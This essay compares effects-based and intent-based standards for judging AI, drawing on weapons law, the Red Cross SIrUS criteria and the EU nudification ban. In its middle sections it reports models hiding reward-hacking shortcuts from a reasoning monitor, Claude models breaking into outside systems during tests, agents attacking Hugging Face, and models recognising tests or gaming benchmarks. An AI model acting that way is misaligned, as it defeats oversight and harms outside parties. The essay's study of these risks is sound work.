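# Judging AI systems by the harm they do in use rather than by what their designers intended

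## Intent, design and effect as grounds for judging a product

An effects-based standard judges a product by its measured or foreseeable effects on people, whatever its makers intended. For artificial intelligence (AI), this would mean starting with the people a system has injured, misled or wrongly turned away. The alternative is to start with designer intent, which is what the makers meant the product to do, as shown by their statements, specifications or policies. AI companies publish a good deal of this material, and it is often the easiest evidence to find, but it may be of little use to a person the system has harmed.

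Weapons lawyers have faced a similar choice since 1868. International law forbids weapons that injure soldiers more than any military purpose requires, but the experts who apply the rule have disagreed about what to examine. Between 1996 and 2001, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to settle the question through its SIrUS Project, which proposed four medical criteria, but governments rejected them. The terms of that debate can be applied to AI, though imperfectly.

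### The design of a bullet and the use of a bullet

A 4-gram rifle bullet travelling at 900 metres a second carries about 1,600 joules of energy. How much of that energy goes into a body depends largely on the bullet's construction. A bullet that flattens on impact gives up more energy and tears a larger wound than one that passes through intact. Such a wound is a design-dependent effect, meaning one that follows foreseeably from how the makers built the product.

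A rifleman chooses whether to aim at an enemy soldier, a farmer or a prisoner, and the bullet's design does not determine whom it hits. The identity of the victim is therefore a use-dependent effect, one that follows from who uses a product, on whom and how. Luck also matters, since the same shot may graze an arm or sever an artery.

A designer's intent is also separate from a product's design and its effect. Two engineers might design the same flattening bullet, one to stop a charging man and the other to kill deer quickly, and it would cause the same wound.

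An effect is foreseeable if a competent person who knew the product could have predicted it before anyone came to harm. Design-dependent effects are foreseeable more or less by definition. McClelland (2003), a British Army lawyer whose job was to review new land equipment, wrote in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that the SIrUS Project started from effects that are "design-dependent and therefore foreseeable". But many use-dependent effects are foreseeable too. For example, anyone who issues rifles to an army knows that some soldiers will misuse them. Anyone who writes a standard therefore has to decide how much of a product's foreseeable use should count against the product.

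Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires each member state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own legal review. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), the ICRC's handbook on the subject, advises states not to assess a weapon in isolation from its expected method of use. According to the ICRC, a weapon's effects result from its design and use together, so neither its design nor its intended purpose is enough to establish that it is lawful. Reviewers must examine the weapon's normal or expected use but need not consider every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully.

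McClelland's version of the test depends on the weapon's "normal intended use". "Intended" here refers mostly to the intentions of the armed forces that will fire the weapon, and the manufacturer's intentions matter little. The armed forces describe the intended use in a document called the concept of use, which the reviewer reads alongside test results and medical reports.

### How the treaty wording changed in translation

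The rule on excessive injury goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which military delegates meeting at Russia's invitation renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grammes. The reasoning in its preamble, which has outlasted the ban, is that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces. Disabling soldiers is enough to do that, so weapons that uselessly worsen the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object.

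This was already a comparison of effects. Greenwood explained in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium* that an ordinary rifle bullet would disable a man, and an exploding one added to his injuries without adding military value. The high-explosive shell was no less deadly and did far more damage, but it stayed lawful because it could disable several men at once or destroy large amounts of property, which rifle fire could not. In assessing military value, the delegates expressly rejected the argument that killing is better than wounding because a wounded man may recover and fight again, and they implicitly rejected the idea that a weapon's savagery is useful because it frightens the other side.

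A draft declaration from Brussels in 1874 turned this reasoning into a general prohibition, and the Hague Regulations on land warfare, adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, made it binding. The authentic text of the Regulations, which is French, bans arms "propres à causer des maux superflus", or roughly "apt to cause superfluous harms". Meyrowitz traced the phrase and its translations from treaty to treaty in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, and the English text reprinted in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front* matches his account of the 1899 version.

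| Document | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels draft, 1874 | propres à causer des maux superflus | calculated to cause unnecessary suffering |
| Hague Regulations, 1899 | propres à causer des maux superflus | of a nature to cause superfluous injury |
| Hague Regulations, 1907 | propres à causer des maux superflus | calculated to cause unnecessary suffering |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | de nature à causer des maux superflus | of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering |

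On a natural reading of the 1907 English, "calculated to cause" makes a weapon unlawful only if its designer was aiming at needless suffering. A manufacturer who only wanted to stop a charging enemy has a defence, however terrible the wounds. He has no such defence under "of a nature to cause", because his aims are irrelevant. (Lawyers once also used "calculated to" to mean "likely to", and the translators may have had that sense in mind.) The Protocol of 1977 put the English back in line with the French, which had not changed in substance, since "propres à" and "de nature à" have, as Meyrowitz pointed out, exactly the same meaning. States had therefore been subject to a rule about the nature of weapons for the seventy years in which the English text suggested a rule about motives.

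Meyrowitz was more troubled by the translation of the noun. "Maux" covers deaths and material damage as well as pain, and "suffering" leaves the first two out. He thought this error had dominated how English- and German-speaking writers understood the rule. The translation affected which effects counted as well as whether intention mattered. Anyone drafting an effects-based rule for another kind of product has to decide both.

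Restoring the better wording did not make the rule easy to apply. At a conference of experts in Lucerne in the mid-1970s, a British military lawyer proposed that the principle should outlaw a weapon only if it "inevitably" caused injury out of proportion to its military effectiveness. Other experts objected that it was enough for the weapon to do so in "normal" use. The two tests differ widely, because hardly any weapon causes excessive injury every time it is fired. Greenwood doubted that "of a nature to" was any clearer. Writing in 1998, he found it difficult to name any weapon introduced into service in the twentieth century that lawyers generally agreed breached the principle. He attributed this partly to the uncertain test and partly to a lack of information, since outsiders seldom know enough about a new weapon to judge either its medical effects or its military value.

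States have had more success with bans on particular weapons, and the drafters of those bans often returned to design or intention as the test. A 1980 protocol on mines and booby-traps forbids any booby-trap "designed to cause" superfluous injury. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently as one of their combat functions. Additional Protocol I also forbids methods of warfare that do severe, lasting and extensive harm to nature. The ban applies if the harm is "intended, or may be expected", so either purpose or foreseeable effect is enough. Drafters can evidently choose among these tests or combine them.

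### The corresponding terms for AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) separated incidents from hazards in a large collection of news reports by checking whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it. A chatbot that would encourage self-harm if a user phrased a question in a certain way is a hazard. An incident occurs when a user phrases the question that way and comes to harm as a result.

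Two of their cases, both from November 2024 and both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, show how the weapons terms apply. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Presumably nobody at Google meant the chatbot to produce such a message, so an inquiry into designer intent would clear the product. An inquiry into effects would take more work. The search case looks largely design-dependent, since the loss of traffic followed from Google's change to its own product. The chatbot case is harder to classify because a chatbot's reply depends on both its training and everything the user has typed, and these are harder to separate than a bullet and the rifleman's aim.

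The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, names the parties. Under Article 3, a provider is, in essence, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. A person who uses a system privately is neither, so the student in the Gemini case was not a deployer, and the nearest counterpart of the rifleman may have no title under the Act.

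People who record incidents do not all assign these roles in the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues replaced such labels with roles assigned under the Act's definitions. Deployment ordinarily means using a system on real tasks or real people, outside testing. The Act does not define the word, but uses "placing on the market" for the first supply of a system in the Union and "putting into service" for supply for first use.

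Article 3 also contains two definitions that play much the same role as "normal or expected use" in a weapons review. The intended purpose of a system is the use for which the provider intends it, including the context and conditions of that use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Designer intent therefore counts only as documented, which includes promises made in advertisements but excludes a developer's private hopes. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose that a company sells a chatbot as a homework tutor and lonely teenagers start to confide in it at night. That use is outside the intended purpose, but any provider with some knowledge of teenagers could have predicted it.

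The Act's provisions on risk management for high-risk systems cover both kinds of use. They reach somewhat further than a weapons review, although neither law requires anyone to imagine every abuse. Their weak point is that the provider writes the description of the intended purpose. The narrower the description, the more of the resulting harm counts as misuse, which the provider can argue was unforeseeable. McClelland similarly warned weapons reviewers that manufacturers emphasize a weapon's good points in their documents, and that a state must check for itself any claim that the weapon is lawful. Records of past incidents help with such checks, because a provider can hardly call a misuse unforeseeable after users of similar systems have harmed themselves or others in that way.

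A reviewer who wanted to condemn the flattening bullet on its effects would need records of the wounds that it and other bullets cause, and a level of injury above which a bullet fails. She would have to separate the damage caused by the bullet's construction from the damage caused by the person who fired it. Because the ICRC describes the rule as a balance between humanity and military necessity, she would also have to weigh the injuries against whatever the bullet achieves that a less harmful one could not. An effects-based standard for AI likewise requires data on harm, a threshold, a way to attribute harm to a system and to the parties behind it, and a way to weigh harm against benefit.

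## The case for judging AI by its effects and the case against

The argument for an effects-based standard has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems harm people through what they do.
2. A developer's intentions are hard to verify and easy to profess.
3. Those intentions are a poor guide to how a trained system will behave.
4. A standard for AI should therefore rest on effects.

Each premise is roughly true, but they do not quite establish the conclusion. They are reasons to distrust intent, but a lawmaker who distrusts intent could still regulate the technology directly, or regulate how companies build and test it, instead of judging AI by its effects. Judging by effects also works only if people can see the effects early enough to act on them, and the most serious objections are about whether they can.

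### Harm and the developer's word

If faulty software turns down a man's loan application, he goes without the money whatever the developer intended. But people care about the intentions of those who hurt them. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that even a dog can tell a kick from a stumble. A user who learns that a company deliberately trained its chatbot to keep her talking late into the night has a grievance that she would not have if the chatbot had picked up the habit by accident. A standard that counted only injuries and losses would leave out this grievance, which is probably acceptable in a safety rule but less so in a court.

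Some effects also leave no trace in the victim's life. Suppose a man uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. She never finds out, so she files no complaint and sees no doctor, yet most people would say he has wronged her. Anyone drafting an effects-based standard has to decide whether such wrongs count, because they won't appear in any record of injuries.

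Designers' intentions are hard to verify. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publicly disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The following April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such information. A spokesperson told the magazine that the model had undergone testing before release. That may well be true, and Google may have been sincere in Seoul, but outsiders could not check either point, and the promise did not help them judge the model.

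Companies also revise their accounts of what went wrong. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, their developer, Anthropic, told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked the letter back. The letter concerned the models' goals rather than the company's, but the difficulty is similar because the developer is best placed to explain an incident and also has the most to lose from the explanation.

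Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has in effect replied to this premise. When Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, published a list of the company's failings that included the letter, Amodei answered with a list of things it had done for safety at a commercial cost. These included backing SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. Costly acts are better evidence of intent than promises because an insincere company has less reason to perform them. But they are still ambiguous. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one, and strict biological safeguards, for example, also protect a company from lawsuits. A sincere company may also build a product that hurts people.

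### What happened when Google penalised a model's reasoning

The developer of a large AI model has less direct control over the product than the maker of a bullet, who specifies its jacket and its core. Developers choose the training data and a method of scoring the model's output, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until the output scores well. The model learns behaviour that earns high scores, which may not be the behaviour the developers intended.

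Google gave an example in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a working program might write one that recognises the grader's test questions and returns the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quoted the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

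Over the course of the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was giving up its shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate that for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and that the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

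This probably happened because the model lost points when its reasoning revealed a shortcut, and training rewarded it equally for abandoning the shortcut or leaving it out of the text. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the decline in the other run.

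This is good evidence that a trained system can move away from its designers' aims while appearing to move towards them, though it is limited because the run was small and contributed to no production model. The example also supports a slightly different claim from the premise, which is that the engineers' knowledge of how training works was a fairly good guide to the outcome even though their intentions were a poor one. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and it offered the accident to illustrate why. Its engineers understood that such a penalty could teach concealment, so people who knew the design could have foreseen the effect.

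Designers' intentions can sometimes help predict harm. An app whose makers advertise it as a way to undress women in photographs will almost certainly do that. A developer with a harmful aim needs the system to work only most of the time, while one who wants to avoid harm has to succeed with every user, every time. A regulator could therefore reasonably act on good evidence of harmful intent while giving developers almost no credit for saying they mean well.

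### Harm that nobody can reverse

A standard based on recorded harm applies only after somebody has been hurt. Societies accept this for many products. A manufacturer recalls a toaster after the first few fires, and the harm done by then is real but limited. The same approach is unacceptable where the harm is both grave and irreversible, such as if an AI system helped someone to start a pandemic. Smaller harms can be irreversible too. Once other people have copied a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl, no court order will retrieve every copy. When the European Union's ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on 2 December 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that "removing content after the harm is done" is not nearly enough.

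Developers recognise the distinction in their own assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the use of its models inside the company. This is presumably because monitoring that catches a problem a day late is useful only if someone can still repair the damage.

The usual reply is to count foreseeable effects as well as recorded ones, and to use tests to establish which effects are foreseeable. In car safety, regulators crash new cars with dummies inside rather than waiting for people to die in them. They can trust the results because researchers have spent decades comparing what happens to dummies with what happens to people. The reply works for AI only if there is similar evidence that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.

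That evidence is thin, partly because a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and might then behave better. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised this concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

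Training can also spoil a test by preparing a model for it. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for unwanted aims and behaviour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game these benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Google's accident is a small example of how such gaming could arise, since training acted on a visible sign of shortcuts and mostly removed the sign.

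Tests may also overstate a danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models that broke into real systems ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products, and that the tests' instructions described the whole environment as a simulation. A model might take risks in a supposed simulation that it would not take elsewhere, although in this case the harm was real.

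Testing is still useful, because a failed test shows that a system can cause the harm in at least some conditions. A provider who wants to dismiss the result should have to explain why those conditions will not arise in use. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the system did not cause the harm on that occasion. An effects-based standard could therefore give more weight to a failure than to a pass. Regulators would then sometimes keep a useful system off the market because of a failure that would never have occurred outside the laboratory. That is probably acceptable when the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, but not when the harm is as minor as a chatbot annoying its users.

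### What a clean record can prove

A system's record of harmless use seems to be better evidence of its safety than any test. Evaluators rely on such records. In its March review, METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusions if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence is. If the chance of a disaster on each occasion is *p*, and the occasions are independent, the chance of *n* occasions passing without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a value for *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million uneventful conversations are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a disaster in roughly every 330,000. That would be reassuring for most harms a chatbot can do, but not for one that could kill thousands of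 people.

The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble past use, which is doubtful when the systems are becoming more capable. A system inclined to cause harm may have a clean record only because it is not yet able to cause it.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates the problem. In the August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not want) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"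 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. But if METR is right, we can learn rather little from the models' record up to July about how their successors will behave, because Anthropic is working to remove the main reason for that record. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on extensive non-public data, suggests that this change may already have begun. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models' ability to automate AI research was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's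 early warning threshold.

Luck affects the record as well. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to join METR, noted in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the company had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and put this down partly to luck. He may be wrong about this case, but the general problem is familiar from drunk driving. Two men drive home equally drunk, and a child runs into the road in front of one of them. Similarly, two companies might release equally reckless chatbots, and a suicidal teenager might happen to use only one of them.

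When a harm is common, good and bad luck tend to cancel out over millions of uses, so a regulator who compares rates of harm will treat companies more fairly than one who reacts to whichever case reaches the newspapers. Comparing rates does not help with disasters that might happen once or never. For those, the regulator has to look at near misses and test results, which are uncertain evidence.

### Where intent still matters

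Criminal courts distinguish murder from manslaughter, although the victim dies in both cases, because blame depends partly on intent. There is no reason to drop this distinction when the instrument is an AI system. A company that trains a model to deceive elderly customers deserves a heavier punishment than one whose model picks up the behavior from its training data, even if the customers lose the same amount.

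Intent also helps to predict whether harm will recur. A well-meaning provider that learns its homework tutor has been giving dangerous dieting advice will usually try to fix the tutor. A provider that meant to cause harm, or was happy to profit from it, may replace a withdrawn product with another under a different name. Engineers also need to know the intended behaviour to tell a malfunction from a feature.

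A legal system can consider both intent and effect. American discrimination law, for example, has rules against deliberate discrimination as well as disparate-impact rules, which concern effects. Whether an AI system is safe enough to stay on the market depends mainly on its effects, but intent matters a good deal in deciding how severely to punish the provider and how far to trust its next product.

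### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some people go further and reject the distinction between purpose and effect. They often quote Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations). Beer's maxim was that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought people trying to understand an organisation should start from its behaviour and set aside the good intentions others attributed to it. He argued that there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose was something it constantly failed to do.

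The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in an April 2025 essay, *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, by taking it literally. A cancer hospital fails to cure some of its patients, but that failure is not its purpose. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but nobody runs them for that reason. Alexander also objected that people who use the phrase tend to pick a system's worst result and imply, without evidence, that whoever is in charge wanted it.

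Defenders of the maxim can reply that Beer offered it as a corrective for managers who believed their own mission statements, not as a definition. A more interesting reply is that if the people in charge know about an effect, could stop it without giving up too much, and leave it alone year after year, then they have accepted it, and it is fair to treat it as part of what they run the system for. The cancer hospital has not accepted its failures in this sense, since its doctors would cure everyone if they could. A social media company that repeatedly declines to fix a feature it knows is harming teenagers might have accepted that harm. This is a sensible claim, but it depends on what people know and can change, which the maxim leaves out, so Alexander could accept the claim and still object to the maxim.

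An effects-based standard is better off without Beer's maxim. Read literally, the maxim would mean that the purpose of the penalty in Google's training run was to teach a model to conceal its shortcuts, which is plainly false. The main attraction of an effects-based standard is that a regulator can hold a provider responsible for an effect without claiming that anyone wanted it. A regulator who called every bad effect a purpose would have to argue about motives again.

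### Rules that name a technology, an intent or an effect

These approaches differ most clearly when they address the same harm. Nudification systems turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. The table sets out three hypothetical bans on them.

| What the ban names | Possible wording | What an inspector must show | How a provider might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
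| A technology | No image generators trained on nude photographs | What the training data contained | Build the same product by another method |
| An intent | No systems designed to undress people without their consent | What the makers were trying to do | Market the product as a tool for fashion designers |
| An effect | No systems that have injured the people they depict | That somebody came to harm | Count on victims who never find out or never complain |

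The ban on the technology is the easiest to enforce, but it would also prohibit harmless products, such as software for teaching anatomy. The ban on an effect addresses what is wrong with nudification, but as worded here, it would require inspectors to wait until someone had been harmed before they could act.

The actual ban, in Article 5(1) of the AI Act, differs from all of these. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text. Point (ba) prohibits supplying or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates" lifelike pictures, video, sound or similar content showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The prohibition applies only when the system does this without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material,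 as defined in an earlier EU directive.

The words "generates or manipulates" describe what a system does, so the designers' aims are irrelevant, as they are under the phrase "of a nature to cause" in the rule on weapons. An inspector does not have to prove that the person in the picture suffered, or even that she knows about it, because the legislators decided in advance that making such a picture without consent is harm enough. This effects-based rule applies early in the chain from system to picture to injury, so it largely avoids the objection about waiting for victims. It covers the case of the colleague whose fake picture stays on a man's phone.

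Consent makes the rule harder to apply because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed. The same system could produce the same picture lawfully for one user and unlawfully for another. The rule is also hard to apply to general-purpose image generators. If one determined user in ten million tricks such a system into producing a nude picture of a neighbour, the system has literally generated prohibited material.

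In practice, the answer seems to depend on the provider's precautions. Kitson (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Judging whether safeguards are "adequate" means examining the design and what the provider could have foreseen, as in a weapons review. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers do not yet know exactly how much protection is enough.

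National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day later, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is far too soon to judge a law. The operators of those sites would have trouble defending themselves under either a ban based on intent or one based on effects, so the exact wording probably matters less for them than for the providers of general-purpose image generators.

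## How the Red Cross tried to define excessive injury in medical terms

Governments banned exploding bullets, dum-dum bullets (whose exposed lead tips expand in the body) and poison gas because they thought them horrific. Nobody had measured how much worse the injuries they caused were than those from the weapons armies kept using. Robin Coupland, a surgeon in the ICRC's medical division, had operated on war casualties in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan and thought doctors could make those measurements.

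Landmines had made the problem pressing. In October 1995 a conference in Vienna considered banning anti-personnel mines, but supporters of a ban could not prove that mines caused superfluous injury and so were already illegal. The same conference adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, again without agreeing that blinding was superfluous injury. In *The Effect of Weapons*, Coupland (1996) argued that an objective definition would help with such questions and proposed nine tests for judging any weapon.

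In March 1996, the month his article appeared, the ICRC held a symposium in Montreux, Switzerland, which concluded that doctors had a responsibility to help define objectively which weapons are abhorrent. A group of experts in weapons, medicine, law and communications then developed the idea as the SIrUS Project, named after the initials of "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the ICRC published the group's report in September 1997. Coupland's *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, an extract from the report, contains the four criteria that replaced his nine tests.

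### Records from five hospitals

Most of the data came from a hospital form. From January 1991, staff at ICRC hospitals in Peshawar and Quetta in Pakistan, Kabul in Afghanistan, Khao I Dang in Thailand and Lokichokio in Kenya completed one for every war-wounded patient who died or left surgical care. They recorded what caused the wound, how long the patient took to arrive, how many operations and units of blood he needed, how long he stayed and whether he lost a leg. The ICRC introduced the form only to keep track of its hospitals' work. By 1997 the database covered 26,636 people.

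Staff did not ask patients whether they were fighters, so that nobody could accuse the ICRC of collecting military information. In the 17,068 records that Coupland analysed in 1996, 35% of the patients were female, under 16 or at least 50 years old, and he presumed that these were civilians. The rule on superfluous injury mainly protects soldiers, who may wear helmets and body armour, so the patients did not fully represent the people it covers. However, a bullet does much the same damage to a civilian's thigh as to a soldier's.

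The hospitals could not count people who died before reaching them, so Coupland relied on military publications for those deaths. These showed that in wars since 1945, between 18% and 22% of casualties had died in the field and a further 2.5% to 4.5% had died after reaching medical care.

### What makes a wound grade 3

Surgeons at these hospitals described wounds with the Red Cross wound classification, which Coupland had devised. It takes seconds to use and needs no special equipment. The ICRC manual *War Surgery* explains the version that ICRC surgeons revised in 2002. The surgeon measures the entry and exit wounds in centimetres. Before operating, she checks whether the cavity between them is wide enough for two fingers. She also notes any fracture, any injury to a vital structure such as the lining of the brain or a major artery, and any metal visible on an X-ray.

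The grade depends on the size of the holes, the cavity and the fracture:

- **Grade 1:** the entry and exit wounds add up to less than 10 cm, there is no two-finger cavity, and any fracture is simple.
- **Grade 2:** the holes add up to less than 10 cm, but there is a cavity or a badly shattered bone.
- **Grade 3:** the holes add up to 10 cm or more, with a cavity or a badly shattered bone.

Suppose a bullet makes a 1 cm hole in the front of a man's thigh, shatters the bone and leaves a 6 cm hole at the back. The holes add up to 7 cm, so the wound is grade 2, which is typical of a modern assault rifle. If the exit hole measured 9 cm, the total would be 10 cm and the wound would be grade 3. When a mine has blown off a limb, the surgeon measures across the open end and automatically records a cavity and a severe fracture. Coupland classed the loss of a leg to a mine as a grade 3 wound.

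The manual deliberately leaves the line between minor and serious fractures imprecise and acknowledges that surgeons working under stress make mistakes. These errors probably matter little when a surgeon is planning an operation, but matter more if a small change in the proportion of grade 3 wounds could make a weapon unlawful.

### Ordinary weapons as the baseline

A lawyer applying the rule on superfluous injury has to compare suffering with military advantage, but the two have no common unit. The SIrUS group instead compared injuries with other injuries. It used the effects of conventional weapons, such as rifles, shells and grenades, as a baseline and looked for effects that went beyond it.

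Coupland had argued for this in 1996. Most people accept that armies will fight with weapons of some ferocity, and most would agree that conventional weapons already cause enough suffering, if not too much. The effects of those weapons can therefore serve as a yardstick, and any worse effects are unnecessary. The ICRC's eight-minute film *The SIrUS project* (1998) centres on the same idea, with the effects of "legitimate and conventional weapons" as the yardstick.

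This made the problem much easier to handle, because a doctor can count operations and deaths without knowing anything about tactics. The baseline also came from actual wars, so nobody had to decide in the abstract how much pain was too much.

But calling the baseline weapons "legitimate" assumes part of the answer. If ordinary rifles set the standard, they can hardly fail it, however badly they injure people. A weapon with no military use would also pass if its wounds were no worse than a rifle's, although all the suffering it caused would be unnecessary. Comparing a weapon's effects with the baseline shows whether they are unusual, which is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether they are excessive.

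The group also had to decide which weapons belonged in the baseline. There is no formal definition of a conventional weapon, so the 1997 report used the term for weapons in current use that rely on missiles or non-nuclear explosions. Buried anti-personnel mines fit this description, and armies had used them widely, but the group excluded them because its data showed that their effects were different. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because including mines would have made the loss of a foot one of the normal effects of conventional weapons.

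### The four criteria and the reasons for them

Under the SIrUS proposal, a weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if, when used against people, its design foreseeably led to any one of the following:

1. a specific disease, a specific abnormal physiological state, a specific abnormal psychological state, a specific and permanent disability, or a specific disfigurement;
2. a field mortality of more than 25%, or a hospital mortality of more than 5%;
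3. grade 3 wounds as measured by the Red Cross wound classification;
4. effects for which there is no well recognized and proven treatment.

The most important word in criterion 1 is "specific." A rifle bullet may blind a man, but it may also hit his arm, and nothing in its design determines which. A blinding laser injures the eye every time. All weapons frighten people, but Coupland regarded ordinary fear as neither specific nor abnormal. A device that caused seizures or psychosis would fail the criterion, as would an agent that produced the body's hormonal response to injury without injuring anybody.

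The group thought people especially abhorred weapons whose designers had used knowledge of the human body to attack a particular part or function of it. It linked this reaction to the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The designers' approach therefore helped justify criterion 1, although a reviewer applying the criterion would look only at the weapon's effect.

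Criterion 2 develops the old rule against weapons that make death inevitable by setting limits on field mortality and hospital mortality. Field mortality is the share of all casualties who die before they reach medical care, and hospital mortality is the share of admitted patients who die. The group considered them separately because some weapons, particularly those that burn, kill days or weeks later. It described both limits as on the conservative side of the established baseline, meaning that ordinary weapons should fall below them.

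Criterion 3 covers weapons that cause very large wounds without attacking any particular part of the body. The treaty of 1899 had prohibited dum-dum bullets by describing their construction, but a lawful bullet could cause similar wounds if it travelled faster. A rule about wounds would close this loophole. It would also allow bullets to be tested before they were used, since the Swiss government had proposed a laboratory method for measuring their potential to cause large wounds.

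Criterion 4 exists because an injury causes more suffering if nobody can treat it. Even the best eye hospitals, for example, had no successful treatment for a retina damaged by a laser. Coupland also complained that governments spent far more on developing weapons than on treating the wounded or recording what weapons did to them. Under this criterion, a government that wanted an unfamiliar weapon would have to know whether doctors could treat the injuries it caused.

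### Which weapons failed

According to Coupland, every weapon that governments had already banned met at least one criterion. Exploding bullets met criteria 2 and 3, because they usually kill or leave a very large wound. Blinding lasers met criteria 1 and 4. Chemical weapons met criterion 1 and possibly 2 and 4. Buried anti-personnel mines, which governments were then debating, met criteria 1, 2 and 3.

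The match with existing bans is weaker evidence for the criteria than it seems. The group knew which weapons governments had prohibited when it wrote the criteria, and it would presumably have rewritten any criterion that failed to rule out poison gas. Weapons that governments had not yet considered are a better test.

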